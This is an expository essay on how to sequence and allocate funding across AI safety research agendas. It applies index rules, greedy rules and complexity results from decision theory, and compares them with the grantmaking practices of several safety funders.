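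Neglect by other funders is a strong reason to fund a complement, but in this model it is no reason to prefer one substitute over another. Suppose another funder has already put 2 units into one agenda and nothing into the other. If both agendas are needed, the next unit raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.55 if spent on the neglected agenda and adds nothing if spent on the other. If either agenda is enough, the next unit adds about 0.09 whichever one it funds.

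The more agendas a plan needs, the less likely it is to succeed on a fixed budget. When a budget of 2 is split equally, the chance of success is 40 per cent if two agendas must succeed, 12 per cent if three must and 2 per cent if four must. Before dividing its money, a funder would do well to ask whether the plan needs every agenda.

### Agendas that must come first

Some agendas can't begin until another is finished. For example, researchers might need a reliable way to measure deception before they can test methods for reducing it. The measurement agenda may have no value of its own, so a ranking that scores each agenda separately would put it last.

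Suppose the funder choosing among A, B and C can't run C's pilot until it has paid 1 for agenda D, which always succeeds but is worth nothing by itself. D's reservation value is −1, but D and C together cost 2 and give a one in ten chance of 40. The bundle's reservation value, the fallback s at which it is just worth its cost, solves 0.1 × (40 − s) = 2. So s is 20, still above A's 8 and B's 5.

The funder should therefore start with D, continue with C, and turn to A and then B only if C fails. This gives an average gain of 7.85, compared with 7.75 for starting with A and 6.5 for ignoring D and C. If D cost more than 2.2, the bundle's value would fall below 8 and A should go first.

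In *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints*, Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues (2020) considered a funding agency that must choose between a long line of research with good odds of moderate results and a shorter, riskier one. They proved that an index rule is still optimal if each agenda has at most one direct prerequisite, so that the agendas form chains or trees. An agenda's index is now the fallback value at which the funder would be indifferent between stopping and continuing optimally along the branch that starts there. The funder then applies Weitzman's rule to the agendas whose prerequisites are complete.

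Once D is finished, C's index is 30, above D's 20. A funder that has started on D therefore has no reason to try another agenda before C. Boodaghians and colleagues call such a run of agendas a macrobox, because the funder can treat it as one large box. The run ends when the next index is lower than the one it started with. If C led to a further agenda with an index of 6, D's index would still be 20, and the funder would try A before the new agenda.

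When the agendas form a tree, the funder starts with those that open no others and works back. Where an agenda opens several branches, the funder merges them into one sequence in descending order of index. If D opened two independent long shots like C instead of one, its index would rise from 20 to 24.7.

Boodaghians and colleagues assume that the agendas' values are independent. Older research on branching bandits allows some links between them. In *Branching bandit processes* (1988), Gideon Weiss studied projects of several types. Working on a project takes time, yields a reward and produces a random number of new projects. He showed that a fixed order of priority among the types, found by Gittins's method, gives the highest discounted reward.

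Suppose a research tool takes one year to build and produces no findings, but allows long shots that each have a 0.2 chance of yielding 1 per year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tool's index is 0.51 if it allows one long shot, 0.58 if it allows two and 0.61 if it allows three. A funder with a reliable alternative worth 0.55 per year should build the tool only if it allows at least two.

*Branching bandits* (Keller and Oldale, 2003) studies the search for the best outcome among many projects with several stages. Projects on the same branch share their early stages, so their payoffs are correlated, but a simple reservation price rule is still optimal. Keller and Oldale's 1994 working paper, *Exploring a Branching Structure*, uses research and development as an example.

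The version of A and C that relied on a shared assumption had no index, because A's result revealed something about C even though C didn't need A. An index works again if a separate test of the assumption, costing 1, must come before both, because everything the test reveals then concerns agendas that come after it. A's index is 9 and C's is 35 if the assumption is true, and both agendas are worthless if it is false. The test's index is 25, the value of s that solves 0.5 × (0.2 × (40 − s) − 1) = 1. The funder runs the test, then tries C and A if the assumption is true, or goes straight to B if it is false. The average gain is 8.6, compared with 8.1 for starting with B.

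Scully and Terenin refer readers to Kevin Glazebrook's work on the related problem of scheduling jobs when some must wait for others. *Index Policies for Stochastic Search in a Forest* applies indices to research projects arranged in separate trees.

### Where the bundles come apart

Bundling fails when there is more than one way to reach an agenda. Suppose one agenda costs nothing once the funder has finished either of two others, and has a one in two chance of being worth 10. The first of those two costs 2 and is certain to be worth 4. The second also costs 2 and has a one in four chance of being worth 8. The best one to start with depends on the value of the best alternative the funder already has.

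| Value of the fallback | Average result of starting with the sure route | Average result of starting with the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.875 |

If the main agenda fails, a funder with no fallback benefits from the route that is sure to yield 4. A funder that already has a fallback worth 5 has no use for that route and can gain only from the long shot, which might yield 8. The fallback therefore reverses the ranking of the two routes, even if it came from an unrelated agenda. An index computed for each route in advance would miss this reversal because it would always rank them the same way.

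Boodaghians and colleagues prove that such networks may have no optimal index rule, and that even a nearly optimal plan can be hard to compute. In their networks, an agenda becomes available once any one of its prerequisites is finished. Their results for trees also don't cover agendas that need two others finished first, which may be common in safety research. For example, a developer might need both a monitor and a test before it can try a new form of oversight.

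If the funder is limited in which agendas it may try, the index may no longer give the best plan, even on a tree. For some limits, including a cap on the number of pilots, Boodaghians and colleagues give a rule that goes through the tree in a set order. At each agenda, the funder pays for it, skips it along with everything it leads to, or stops. The result is at least half of the best plan's average value, minus all of that plan's costs. This guarantee can be weak. The best plan for A, B and C without a cap has an average value of 11.2 and costs 2.35, so the guarantee is 3.25 out of a possible 8.85.

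Researchers have also studied projects whose rewards depend on which other projects are present. *Index Policies and a Novel Performance Space Structure* constructs an optimal policy for one class of these problems by splitting the system into two parts. But an index needs more conditions to be optimal here than some researchers had believed. *Open bandit processes with uncountable states and time-backward effects* gives a case where the Gittins index is not optimal, and a condition under which it is.

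### Diminishing returns and the greedy rule

Many substitutes, like independent safeguards, still add value when combined, but each adds less than the one before. These diminishing returns make it safer to fund whichever agenda adds the most at each step. This greedy rule chose B and then C under the hard budget of two pilots, for an average value of 9.4 out of a possible 9.5.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, worked out when a funder that learns as it goes can rely on this rule. Let Δ(e | o) be the average value that agenda e would add, given the results o that the funder has seen so far. The problem is adaptive submodular if

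Δ(e | o) ≥ Δ(e | o′)

whenever o′ contains all the results in o and possibly more. In other words, no agenda's expected contribution ever rises as results come in. The independent agendas A, B and C meet this condition. C would add 4 on average at the start, 3.4 once the funder has B's 6, and 3 once it has A's 10.

If the condition holds and no agenda's expected contribution is ever negative, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best adaptive plan's value when both make k grants. At any point, the best plan's k grants could together add at most k times as much as the greedy rule's next grant, because no grant will add more later than it would now. Each greedy grant therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best plan. After k grants, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

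With bad estimates, a funder is still guaranteed at least 39 per cent of the best plan's value if each grant adds at least half as much as the best available one would have. A funder with the money to make twice as many grants as the best plan is guaranteed at least 86 per cent of that plan's value if it follows the greedy rule accurately.

Golovin and Krause also show how a funder can calculate a bound for its own case, which is often tighter than the general guarantee. At the start, A, B and C would add 5, 6 and 4, and none can add more later, so no plan with two pilots can be worth more than 6 + 5 = 11. The funder therefore knows, without finding the best plan, that the greedy rule's 9.4 is at least 85 per cent of the best possible value.

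The greedy rule loses its guarantee when agendas are complements, because the first adds little until the second is in place. Suppose a monitor and a test cost 1 each and are worth 10 together but nothing apart, while two other agendas cost 1 each and always add 1 each. With a budget of 2, the greedy rule funds the two other agendas and gets 2 instead of 10. The monitor and test could be worth any amount more than 10 together, so the rule doesn't guarantee any fixed share of the best result.

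If the funder knows that the monitor and the test belong together, it can treat them as a single item that costs 2, so the greedy rule chooses correctly. If the funder has to search for such groups, the work becomes laborious, because 20 agendas form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three.

Results can also make agendas complements. When A and C share an assumption, C adds 4 on average at the start but 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6 after A succeeds, and this increase breaks the condition. With two pilots, the greedy rule still gets 9.4, while the best plan gets 11.0. In Golovin and Krause's extreme cases, several results together reveal where a treasure is hidden, but each is useless alone. No practical rule can guarantee a reasonable share of what the best plan would find in such cases.

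Golovin and Krause note that a proxy for value sometimes has diminishing returns when value itself doesn't. This can help a funder that needs several agendas to succeed. If the agendas are independent, the logarithm of their joint chance of success is the sum of the logarithms of their separate chances. In the budget example, once each agenda has some money, every further unit adds less to that sum. The funder can then give each new unit to the agenda whose chance of success would rise by the largest percentage. With two identical agendas, this leads to the equal split. The measure is useful only after every necessary agenda has received a first grant, so it can't guide those first grants.

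## How hard the best plan is to compute

The greedy rule is quick because the funder only compares the grants it could make next. To find the best plan, the funder has to consider every situation those grants could lead to. If each of n agendas can be in k states, there are kⁿ joint states, and a complete plan specifies what to fund in each of them. For 20 agendas with 10 states each, that is 10²⁰. With an index rule, the funder instead solves 20 separate problems with 10 states each.

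Each extra agenda makes the joint problem ten times larger, so a computer that processed a billion joint states per second would take about 17 minutes for 12 such agendas and about 3,200 years for 20. An index also saves work later, because each result changes the state of only one agenda and the funder needs to look up only one new number.

This saving is possible because, when agendas are independent and stay the same while unfunded, what happens to the other 19 doesn't change what the twentieth can still deliver. The funder can therefore compare each agenda with a sure payoff instead of with every combination of the others' states. Scully and Terenin point out that this is unusual, since there is little hope of saying much about the best policy for decision problems in general. Independence alone isn't enough, because several of the hard problems below have independent agendas and are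 hard for some other reason.

### What a hardness result means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take a very long time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

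One NP-hard problem, called partition, is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. There are only 2,048 ways to split 12 numbers, so a computer can try them all instantly, but there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to split 60.

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. If a planning problem is PSPACE-hard, the best plan may be too long to write down or check.

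These results describe the worst case as the list of agendas grows. They give a funder good reason not to expect a formula that is always right and quick to compute, like the reservation value in Weitzman's problem. They don't show that the best plan is hard to compute for any particular list of a dozen agendas, or that a simple rule would do much worse than that plan.

### Unequal costs under a hard budget

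In budgeted learning, the funder runs tests within a fixed budget and then backs one agenda. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2012; first presented in 2004) proves that this problem is NP-hard when the tests differ in cost.

The proof uses agendas that are either perfect or worthless. Suppose the budget is 10. One agenda costs 6 to test and has a 60 per cent chance of being perfect, while two others each cost 5 and have a 50 per cent chance. The funder can test the first, for a 60 per cent chance of finding a perfect agenda, or the other two, for a 75 per cent chance. With a long list, choosing which agendas to test becomes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space, which is NP-hard. The chance that every tested agenda is worthless is the product of the individual chances, so their logarithms add up as the values of the packed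 items do.

Madani and colleagues left open whether the problem is still NP-hard when all tests cost the same. Even with equal costs, the best plan can be complicated. In one of their examples, the funder can run two tests and has three agendas, whose counts of successes and failures are 1 and 1, 5 and 2, and 21 and 11. The best plan is to test the first agenda, then test it again if it succeeds or test the second if it fails. The agenda chosen under this plan has an expected success rate of 0.731, compared with 0.725 for the best plan that starts with the second agenda and 0.723 for the best that starts with the third.

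There are too many possible plans to check them all. If each test has two possible results, there are n^(2ᵇ − 1) plans for n agendas and b tests. With 12 agendas, there are about 36 million plans for three tests, and for ten tests the number of plans has more than 1,100 digits.

Dynamic programming avoids most of this work. The funder starts with the situations in which the budget has run out and works backwards, recording the best next test in each. Because only the counts of successes and failures matter, many different sequences of results lead to the same situation. This table gives the number of situations:

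| Tests in the budget | 3 agendas | 12 agendas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,008 | 131 million |
| 20 | 230,230 | 1.8 trillion |
| 40 | 9.4 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

For a fixed number of agendas, the computation needed to find the best plan grows only polynomially with the budget, as Madani and colleagues point out. It grows much faster with the number of agendas.

### Adopting an agenda without a pilot

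The funder's problem is also NP-hard when the funder may adopt an agenda without piloting it, even if the agendas are independent and there is no hard budget. Fu and colleagues proved this using agendas worth 0, ½ or 1, with costs and probabilities chosen so that the funder only has to decide the order of the pilots.

In Fu and colleagues' construction, one agenda has an expensive pilot and a high reservation value. The high cost is a reason to leave it until last, because if everything else is worth nothing, the funder can adopt it untested and save the cost of the pilot. But the high reservation value is a reason to try it early. They set the numbers so that finding the best order means splitting the other agendas into two groups as balanced as possible, which would solve the partition problem. The construction needs the middle value of ½, because if every agenda is worth either 0 or 1,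 a computer can find the best plan quickly.

*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) showed that the problem is in NP, because a computer can quickly work out the stopping thresholds and the plan's value when given a proposed order. Before that, as far as anyone knew, the problem could have been as hard as anything in PSPACE.

Both teams also found an approximation scheme, which lets the funder find a plan within any chosen error of the best, such as 1 per cent. For a fixed error, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which counts as fast, but that power rises as the error shrinks. Beyhaghi and Cai's version tries many ways of rounding the agendas' values. If the number of ways were the number of agendas raised to the tenth power, 12 agendas would mean trying about 62 billion roundings.

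For a list that short, exact dynamic programming is easier. The funder only has to track which agendas it has tried and the best value so far. With twelve agendas and nine possible values for each, there are at most about 450,000 such combinations.

The funder can also compare Weitzman's rule with a few simple variants. Each variant reserves one agenda as a fallback that the funder may adopt only without testing it, and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. With 12 agendas there are 13 plans to compare, and Beyhaghi and Cai prove that the best of them always secures at least 80 per cent of the best achievable gain. In Doval's example with schools X and Y, the best of the three simple plans is worth 2.5625 out of a possible 2.625, or 98 per cent.

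### Several routes to the same agenda

When each agenda has at most one direct prerequisite, a computer can find the best plan quickly. Boodaghians and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard if the funder can reach an agenda through any one of several others, or if certain limits apply to which agendas it may try. In both cases, even guaranteeing 99.97 per cent of the best result is NP-hard. The percentage applies only to the value of the agenda the funder uses, and costs count in full.

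They measure the result this way because a percentage of the net gain can be misleading. With A, B and C, the best plan gains 8.85 and starting with B gains 8.3, which is 94 per cent as much. If all three agendas also need a prerequisite that costs 8.5 and is worth nothing by itself, the best plan gains 0.35 and starting with B loses 0.2, which is worse than doing nothing. The difference between the two plans is 0.55 in both cases.

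The theorem leaves open whether a fast method could guarantee 99 per cent. Boodaghians and colleagues prove that there is always a fixed set of agendas that achieves at least half by their measure, but finding that set may also be too hard.

### Agendas that change while unfunded

Restless agendas, which change even when nobody funds them, are even harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that finding the best plan for them is PSPACE-hard, even if the agendas change completely predictably. The later journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, describes the problem as "complete for polynomial space", which means it is also in PSPACE.

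Timing makes the best plan hard to compute when agendas are restless. Under Gittins's conditions, an unfunded agenda stays the same, so the funder can ignore it until its index is the highest. Restless agendas change in every round whether or not they are funded, so the funder has to plan for when each will be most worth backing. Suppose 12 agendas go through fixed cycles while unfunded, and the lengths of the cycles are the first 12 prime numbers, from 2 to 37 rounds. The agendas have 197 states in total, but if none is funded, the same combination of states recurs only once every 7.4 trillion rounds.

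*Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) explains that the hardness of unrestricted restless problems rules out approximation algorithms, and looks for special cases that allow them. *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a similar result for a funder that wants to keep costs low. The proof encodes a computer program with limited memory as a restless problem, so that even an approximately optimal plan would reveal whether the program ever halts.

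These results are compatible with Whittle's rule performing well on large numbers of similar projects, because the worst cases come from agendas designed to be difficult. *LP-based policies for restless bandits* (2021) studies rules based on linear programming, a standard optimisation method that computers can run quickly, and identifies when their loss disappears as the number of agendas grows.

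Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved a stronger result for networks of queues, in which jobs compete for several servers. Any method that always finds the best plan must take exponential time in the worst case, even if NP-hard problems have fast solutions. A research programme could resemble such a network if its projects had to pass through the same computing clusters and review teams.

### Linked values

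When agendas' values are correlated, the funder has to balance finding a good agenda quickly against learning about the others. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) connects this to the uniform decision tree problem, in which, for example, a doctor tries to identify which of m equally likely diseases a patient has, using as few tests as possible on average.

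For linked agendas, each "disease" is a complete combination of the agendas' values, and each pilot is a test. The funder can stop once it has a good enough agenda, even if it can't yet tell which combination is true. Chawla and colleagues prove that, when the aim is to minimise total cost, the funder's problem and the diagnosis problem are almost equally hard to approximate, so a better method for either would give a better method for the other.

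The equivalence gives a fast method for finding a plan whose cost is greater than the best plan's by a factor roughly proportional to the logarithm of m. Slower methods, which still take less than exponential time, can keep this factor constant. It is not known whether a fast method can do the same, and the best proven lower limit on a fast method's factor is 4.

The logarithmic guarantee is useful only if there are few combinations. If each of n agendas can succeed or fail and every combination is possible, m is 2ⁿ and its logarithm is proportional to n. When all pilots cost 1, funding every pilot already keeps the total cost within n times the minimum. The guarantee is stronger if a shared assumption rules out most combinations, as in the example where A and C could end in only three ways.

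All of this assumes the funder knows the probability of every combination. In their 2020 paper, Chawla and colleagues considered a searcher with only a limited number of past examples to learn from. They proved that any limit it can guarantee on the ratio of its cost to that of the best fully adaptive plan must grow at least as fast as the number of boxes. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the searcher lacks information. In the earlier example, where the first few prices encode the location of a free item, five prices with ten possible values each would give 100,000 combinations. A searcher with 1,000 examples would have seen at most 1 per cent of them.

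The table compares these problems.

| Constraint or dependence | Exact method | Guarantee from a fast method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agendas that wait while unfunded, with no cap | One index per agenda | Best plan | Scully and Terenin |
| Fixed budget for tests | Dynamic programming over test results | 22% of the best value if tests cost the same | Madani and colleagues; Goel and colleagues |
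| Adoption without a pilot | Dynamic programming over agendas tried and best value | Any chosen share below 100% | Fu and colleagues; Beyhaghi and Cai |
| At most one direct prerequisite each | One index per agenda, including what it leads to | Best plan | Boodaghians and colleagues |
| Several routes to an agenda | Dynamic programming over agendas tried and best value | A fixed set achieves half by their measure, but may be hard to find | Boodaghians and colleagues |
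| Agendas that change while unfunded | Dynamic programming over joint states | None in general; nearly optimal for many agendas under extra conditions | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis; *LP-based policies for restless bandits* |
| Linked values, known probabilities, lowest total cost | Dynamic programming over results so far | Cost within a factor of roughly log m | Chawla and colleagues |
| Linked values, past examples only, lowest total cost | None | Cost within about 4.4 times that of the best fixed-order plan | Chawla and colleagues; Gergatsouli and Tzamos |

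The guarantees for linked values don't carry over to a searcher that maximises value minus costs.

### What a funder can compute

A funder with a dozen simple agendas can often find the best plan exactly. If each agenda has one pilot that either succeeds or fails, then at any point each agenda is untried, successful or failed. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible situations, which a laptop can work through in seconds. Links between agendas don't add any situations, because the results so far determine the funder's beliefs about the rest. The results also determine how much money is left and which prerequisites are complete, so the same calculation can handle hard budgets, prerequisites and the option to adopt an agenda without a pilot. Twenty agendas have about 3.5 billion situations, which a larger computer can still work through.

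The best plan is harder to compute when agendas have many stages. Twelve agendas with ten states each have a trillion joint states, and storing one number for each would take about 8 terabytes. A funder with more agendas or more stages has to look ahead to only some of the possible states.

Madani and colleagues tested a lookahead rule for budgeted learning. Before each test, the funder works out how much it would gain by spending all the remaining tests on each agenda alone, then runs one test on the agenda with the largest gain. In their example with two tests and three agendas, this rule finds the best plan. A rule that looks only one test ahead would start with the second agenda, because no single result from the first could change the final choice, although two successes in a row could. When all agendas had the same costs and prior odds, a simpler rule did best in their experiments.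 Under that rule, the funder keeps testing an agenda until a test fails, then moves to the next.

Simulation works for more complicated problems. For each grant it could make next, the funder draws possible results at random, uses a simple rule to choose the later grants, and compares the average outcomes. Under the hard budget of two pilots, for example, starting with A was worth 9.5 and funding B and C was worth 9.4. The funder would need about 63,000 simulated runs of each plan to tell them apart reliably, which is easy for a computer.

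Uncertainty in the estimates limits the funder much more than computing does. In that example, C is estimated to have a 10 per cent chance of success. If its real chance is just above 10.5 per cent, funding B and C becomes the better plan. No specialist could tell those two probabilities apart, and more computing would not help the funder choose. Choosing the wrong plan would lose little value, though, since even at 12 per cent funding B and C is worth 10.1 and the other plan is worth 9.8.

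Links between agendas make the estimates harder still. A funder needs 12 probabilities for 12 independent agendas that either succeed or fail, but 4,095 if the agendas can be linked in any way. Boodaghians and colleagues also calculate how many past results a searcher would need to estimate the values well enough. If all values and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the searcher wants to come within 0.1 of the best plan, their bound for 12 agendas with at most one prerequisite each is roughly 1,200 results per agenda, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For more general order constraints, it is about 1.7 million.

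## What safety funders do, and how good their estimates are

Safety funders have to get their probabilities and values from people's judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving have explained how they turn that judgement into grants. None of the three mentions a Gittins index or a reservation value in its explanation, but parts of what they do resemble the rules described so far.

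### The S-process: evaluators take turns

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a small number of donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the following steps:

1. A group of evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications. For each one, every recommender draws a marginal value curve, which shows how much good each further dollar would do.
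2. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn it assigns money to the application that the recommender's curves put first.
3. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, discuss them and revise their curves. The algorithm then runs again with the new curves.
4. The donors draw similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each recommender directs. They can also change the final amounts.

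Suppose two recommenders, P and Q, have $400,000 to assign in steps of $100,000. Each cell shows how much a recommender values the first and second $100,000 given to an application, regardless of which recommender assigns it.

| Application | P's values | Q's values |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 6 | 4, then 2 |
| Y | 7, then 3 | 5, then 4 |
| Z | 1, then 0 | 9, then 6 |

P gives its first grant to X, and Q gives its first to Z. P values a first grant to Y at 7 and a second grant to X at 6, so P funds Y next. Q gives its second grant to Z. Half the money goes to Z, which P thinks is nearly worthless. If the algorithm averaged P's and Q's curves instead, X would get half the money and Z a quarter. The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

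On each turn the algorithm chooses greedily by marginal value. It works much like an index rule, because an application's marginal value depends only on that application's curve and the money it already has. But separate curves can't show that two applications do the same job or depend on each other, so the recommenders have to notice this themselves and adjust their curves. The algorithm also doesn't calculate what a grant would reveal, so a recommender who wants to pay for information has to include its value in the curve.

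In 2025, twelve recommenders advised Tallinn to give $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund had expected a total of $10–20 million, so its budget was not a hard limit. More than a quarter of the money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. FAR AI, a research non-profit, would have to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full pledge of $719,000. Payment therefore depends on whether other donors agree with the recommenders, which is not the same as whether the research works.

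The curves remain useful after the round ends. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the algorithm with an extra $5 million and with an extra $15 million. With the smaller sum, the biosecurity group SecureBio would get $780,000 and METR, which evaluates AI systems, would get $220,000. With the larger sum, SecureBio would get $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. Which organisation gets more depends on the budget, so a single ranking could not represent both results.

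The process is weaker at learning over time. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide to its 2026 round, a round takes six to eight months and has different recommenders from the last one. The new recommenders can learn from earlier grants only if someone tells them what those grants achieved.

Applicants also request a smaller "speculation grant", which usually arrives within a month of approval. Winning one is the normal way to qualify for evaluation by recommenders, so although more than 95 per cent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one, this doesn't mean that most requests succeed. About 40 people make these grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million, and their individual budgets grow through adjustments that the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls "impact futures". A speculation grant could serve as a pilot, but its main purpose is speed, and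 a few months is a short time to learn much about a research agenda.

### The Alignment Project: one broad round

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. In its first round, the project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

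The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute chose among more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff first judged every proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and about six in ten of the shortlisted applications received funding.

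This order saves reviewers' time, just as a cheap first pilot saves money on an expensive second one. But from a proposal, reviewers can learn only whether a team has a convincing plan. They find out whether the idea works after paying for the research.

Funding 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics looks like the first stage of explore-then-commit, but the second stage is missing. The institute expected to take new applications in summer 2026 when it announced the grants that February. It now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. Results from the 60 projects are useful for future allocation only if some funder has money ready for the successful ones. Other members of the coalition could provide that money, and some are much larger than the institute's grant programme.

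### Coefficient Giving: stages and large commitments

Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed |

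A founder who makes good progress can apply for the next stage after three months. Tailwind is therefore closer to a Gittins policy than to explore-then-commit, because the funder can reconsider whenever a project's state changes. However, staff decide by judgement instead of calculating an index.

Funding projects in stages can save a great deal of money. Suppose a project has three stages, which cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. A funder that commits to all three stages pays $111 million per project, or $2.2 billion per success. Suppose instead that the funder checks projects after each of the first two stages. If 30 per cent pass the first check, a third of those pass the second, and neither check rejects a project that would have succeeded, the average cost falls to 1 + 3 + 10 = $14 million per project, or $280 million per success.

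All of that saving comes from the quality of the checks. If the funder dropped the same share of projects at random, it would still pay $14 million on average, but only one project in 200 would succeed. The cost per success would rise to $2.8 billion, which is more than it would be with no checks.

Coefficient Giving explains the purpose of a first stage of funding most directly in its *Request for Proposals* for new grantmaking funds, which concerns global health, not AI safety. It says that pre-seed money is for learning and carries no promise of further funding, and that it will make sense to wind some of the funds down. A funder that never winds anything down is paying for pilots without using the results.

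The $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, is nearly five times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the work needs. Those conditions limit the risk that money arrives faster than Resolution can use it, but they don't test whether its approach to alignment is working, so the first $108 million isn't a pilot in Weitzman's sense.

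One reason to commit this much at once is that Resolution plans several interacting areas of research with close communication between the teams, which separate small grants might not reproduce. Resolution also says it will look for evidence of why alignment is hard, so a failure could still help the field. But a funder that wants the option to stop should agree at the beginning which results would lead it to stop, because the $52 million condition won't settle that.

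Coefficient Giving has also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's renewal is more than double what it received in the previous four years. The funder can judge these organisations by their records, and giving more money to a few strong organisations resembles the commitment stage of explore-then-commit.

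| Practice | Closest rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| S-process | Greedy choice by marginal value | Evaluators take turns, and the algorithm doesn't calculate the value of learning |
| Alignment Project | First stage of explore-then-commit | No similar round to follow in 2026 |
| Project Tailwind | Gittins policy with checkpoints | Staff judgement replaces the index |
| Resolution grant | Commitment to one organisation | The conditions concern hiring and computing, not research results |

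### What experts think is promising

A funder can get numbers for whole agendas by asking specialists. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts about the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research, then ranked the areas by potential impact. The most promising directions centred on early warning and monitoring of AI risks. They included evaluations of capabilities such as deception, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts also favoured better oversight of AI agents and research on how capabilities emerge and grow as models get larger.

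A ranking of this kind leaves out neglectedness, one of the three factors in the importance, tractability and neglectedness score, so it can't show where the next dollar would do the most good. Capability evaluations could deserve first place and still be a poor choice for a funder if others already fund the best work. The ranking also treats the areas as separate, so a funder that funded the top ten could end up with many ways to detect a problem but no way to fix it.

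An average also doesn't show how much experts disagree, and safety evaluators can disagree widely. In the 2025 S-process, recommenders in the main track assigned $46,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while those in a smaller track concerned with freedom assigned it $1.56 million. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the main track assigned $1.42 million and the freedom track $77,000. These gaps arise partly because recommenders have less reason to support an organisation once others have funded it, and partly because the tracks have different interests, so they don't measure error alone.

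Averaging recommenders' views helps if they disagree because their estimates are noisy. But if one of them knows something the others don't, averaging loses part of that knowledge, and the S-process's tendency to follow the most enthusiastic recommender looks better.

### Why the winners look better than they are

When a funder picks the highest-scoring agendas from a long list, it tends to pick ones that evaluators have overrated. This happens even if evaluators are right on average, because an agenda can reach the top by being good or by getting a lucky score.

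To correct for this, the funder moves each score towards the average of all agendas:

corrected estimate = average + w × (score − average)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance measures how much the agendas' true values differ, and the noise variance measures how much scores differ from those true values. The formula is exact if the true values and the scoring errors both follow bell curves.

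Suppose agendas are worth 4 on average, one gets a score of 8, and the noise variance is three times the prior variance. Then w is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the corrected estimate is 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5. Three quarters of the agenda's apparent advantage was probably noise. A funder that requires a value of at least 6 would have backed the agenda based on its original score, but should turn it down based on the corrected estimate.

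The problem is worse for the highest-scoring agenda on a long list. With 105 agendas, the same noise and a prior variance of 1, the highest score would average about 9.1, but the agenda with that score would be worth only about 5.3.

If all scores are equally noisy, the correction lowers high scores without changing the order. The order can change when evaluators know some agendas better than others. Suppose a familiar agenda scores 6, with a noise variance a third of the prior variance. Its corrected estimate is 5.5, so it now ranks above the unfamiliar agenda that scored 8.

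Asking more evaluators improves an estimate, but less so if they make the same mistakes. In each row below, the average score is 8 and each evaluator's noise variance is three times the prior variance.

| Who gave the score | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| One evaluator | 5.0 |
| Ten evaluators with unrelated errors | 7.1 |
| Ten evaluators who share half of their error variance | 5.5 |
| Any very large number who share half of their error variance | 5.6 |

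Safety specialists read the same papers and often know one another, so they probably share some errors. If so, a panel of fifty might be little better than a panel of ten, and a funder would gain more from adding evaluators with a different background than from adding more specialists.

Following the most enthusiastic evaluator increases the bias. If six evaluators with unrelated errors of this size all score an agenda that is worth 4, the highest score averages about 6.2. The S-process reduces this risk by having recommenders discuss their differences and revise their curves. A funder should still expect projects with a single strong supporter to disappoint more often than that supporter predicts.

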